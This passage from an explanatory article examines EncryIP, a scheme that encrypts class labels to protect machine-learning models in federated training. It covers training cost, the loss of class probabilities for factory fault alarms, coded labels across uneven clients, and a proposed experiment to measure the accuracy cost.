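Every answer is wrong. But if the thief renames "overheating" as "normal running" and gives the other three answers their true names, only imbalance is misclassified. The thief would then be right 90% of the time with the factory's usual mix of states. A better test of a wrong key would measure accuracy after the best possible renaming of the answers.

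### Training time

Mu and colleagues compared EncryIP with three other ways to protect a model for three customers. PR puts a watermark in the weights, DeepIPR uses passports, and EW teaches the network special responses to hidden test inputs. ResNet18 took this many minutes to train:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.6 | 22.2 | 56.3 |
| EncryIP | 17.6 | 23.4 | 66.0 |
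| EW | 17.8 | 24.0 | 66.3 |
| PR | 53.4 | 67.5 | 166.7 |
| DeepIPR | 55.0 | 66.4 | 170.3 |

PR and DeepIPR take about three times as long because they train a separate model for each customer. A single PR run on CIFAR-100 takes about 56 minutes, no longer than unprotected training. EncryIP's advantage therefore grows with the number of customers who need distinguishable versions and disappears when all members of a federation accept the same model.

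EncryIP took 17% longer than unprotected training on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, and 24% longer on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. The larger output layer can't explain the extra time. ResNet18 feeds 512 features into its last layer, so 203 additional outputs add about 104,000 weights to a network of some 11 million, or 1%. EW, which keeps the ordinary output layer, took just as long as EncryIP. The extra time may come from how the experiments handled the additional training examples, or from ordinary variation, since Mu and colleagues give only one time for each combination.

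The messages in a federation would also grow by about 1% for a network of this size. Encrypting five labels and decrypting a diagnosis take almost no time, whereas Kanpak and colleagues needed minutes for each query to an encrypted model.

### Alarms without probabilities

For a factory, losing the class probabilities in decryption may matter more than losing half a point of accuracy. Suppose stopping a machine unnecessarily costs €500 and missing a damaged bearing costs €10,000. With p as the probability of bearing damage, the factory should stop the machine when

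p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 500,

which means whenever p exceeds 4.8%. If the network gives imbalance a probability of 0.6 and bearing damage 0.3, EncryIP reports only "imbalance" and the machine keeps running.

Factories also use probabilities to balance false alarms against missed defects, as in Rachinger and colleagues' solder inspection. They can't adjust that balance if they receive only class names.

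Dietterich and Bakiri found that error-correcting codes can give reliable class probabilities, so the coding itself doesn't rule them out. EncryIP's software could send the three most likely codewords, each randomised separately and paired with its probability. A customer with a key could then read "imbalance, 0.6" and "bearing damage, 0.3", while an outsider could read only the probabilities. Those would still tell the outsider something, because a network probably gives its highest probabilities when a machine is running normally. They would also make it easier for a customer to copy the model.

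The probabilities also need checking in a federation. *FedCal* (2024) found that uneven labels across clients make the shared model's confidence less reliable. A factory could correct this with some of its own labelled recordings, but only if it receives the probabilities.

### Coded labels when clients differ

Differences between clients can reduce accuracy far more than label encryption did in the centralised tests. In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026), the accuracy of federated averaging on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.5% to 17.2% as the number of distinct groups of clients rose from two to ten. That experiment used ordinary labels, and encrypted labels could make the problem better or worse.

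One problem is that training on a client's data lowers the scores for any class missing from that data, as Kanpak and colleagues explain. Suppose the largest factory has no recordings of bearing damage, and the original codebook gives that class the codeword (4, 5, 1). Training on the factory's data lowers the scores for 4 in the first part and 5 in the second, because no other state uses them. The model still learns to output 1 in the third part, because imbalance and overheating also use it.

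After averaging, the network might recognise only some parts of the codeword. If it took the second part from the codeword for imbalance, the output would be (4, 4, 1). This output is malformed, so the key (1, 1) would decrypt it to overheating and the key (2, 3) to normal running. An ordinary classifier might also miss the damage, but it would at least choose the state with the next highest score.

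Sharing outputs between classes can also help rare classes. In *Federated Multiple Label Hashing (FedMLH)*, Dai, Dun and colleagues (2021) tested coded labels on problems with thousands of classes. They randomly assign the classes to a smaller number of groups several times, and train a separate network to predict the groups each time. A class's score is the average score of its groups. On a collection of legal texts with 3,993 classes, using ten clients with different common classes, the method was right 59.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for federated averaging. Most of the improvement came from rare classes.

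Similarly, in the milling-machine codebook, 20% of the recordings have a 1 in the third part, although only 7% show bearing damage. But FedMLH shrinks the output layer and averages over several networks, while EncryIP enlarges the output layer and requires every part to be correct. Dai and colleagues' gains are therefore weak evidence of how EncryIP would perform with five states.

In *Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without Sharing Embeddings*, Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2021) tested secret codewords on data split as unevenly as possible. Each of 1,000 users had recordings, photographs or handwriting from only one person, and trained the shared network towards a secret codeword from an error-correcting code. The trained network accepted more than 80% of genuine users and fewer than 10% of impostors. Ordinary labels did better in most cases, but longer codewords narrowed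 the gap.

Hosseini and colleagues provide the closest evidence that a federation can learn from secret codes when every client lacks almost every class. However, they used a training method designed for clients with a single class, and each user only had to recognise their own codeword. Users also set their own acceptance threshold from the network's scores, which they couldn't do with EncryIP's decrypted answers.

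A wider output layer seems fairly harmless in federated training. Najafi, Tavassolipour and Shariatpanahi (2026) gave each class several outputs in *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew*. Accuracy did not improve when each client always trained the same output for a class. It rose from 67.9% to 70.5% on drawings and photographs in one setting, averaged over three runs, when they picked one of the outputs at random for every image. The clients in these tests differed in the style of their images, not in their mix of labels.

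The random version also suggests that a network could handle several codewords for normal running, chosen at random to hinder frequency analysis. Najafi and colleagues count an answer as correct if any of the right class's outputs has the highest score. EncryIP would have to apply this rule to whole codewords, because picking the best value for each part separately could mix two codewords for the same state.

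### An experiment to measure the cost

A useful experiment would train the same network on machine-fault recordings in four ways:

1. With ordinary labels.
2. With three copies of each ordinary label, to measure the effect of a wider output layer alone.
3. With EncryIP's randomly chosen codewords.
4. With codewords that differ in all three parts, and software that corrects single errors.

Each version should start with the same weights in its feature-extraction layers and have its learning rate tuned separately. Every repeat should use a new codebook, because some codebooks separate rare faults better than others.

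The experiment would then distribute the recordings among the clients more and more unevenly. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes the two usual methods. One gives every client a fixed number of classes. The other draws each client's share of a class from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter β. A large β spreads each class almost evenly, while a small β gives most of it to a few clients.

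As well as overall accuracy, the experiment should report accuracy separately for each client's well-represented, rare and missing classes, the division used in *FedCC* (2026). It should also count malformed outputs, compare the accuracy of single parts with that of whole codewords, and record how many rounds each version needs. For factories, the most useful figure might be the share of damaged bearings that each version misses at the same rate of false alarms. EncryIP would need to pass on its probabilities for that comparison.

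If results varied as much between runs as in Mu and colleagues' tests, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, ten repeats would measure a difference to within roughly 0.45 points. Uneven federations probably vary more and would need more repeats. The main result would be how the accuracy gap between ordinary and encrypted labels changes as β falls. Many firms would accept a gap that stayed near half a point, but one that grew to several points for rare faults would defeat the purpose of training together.
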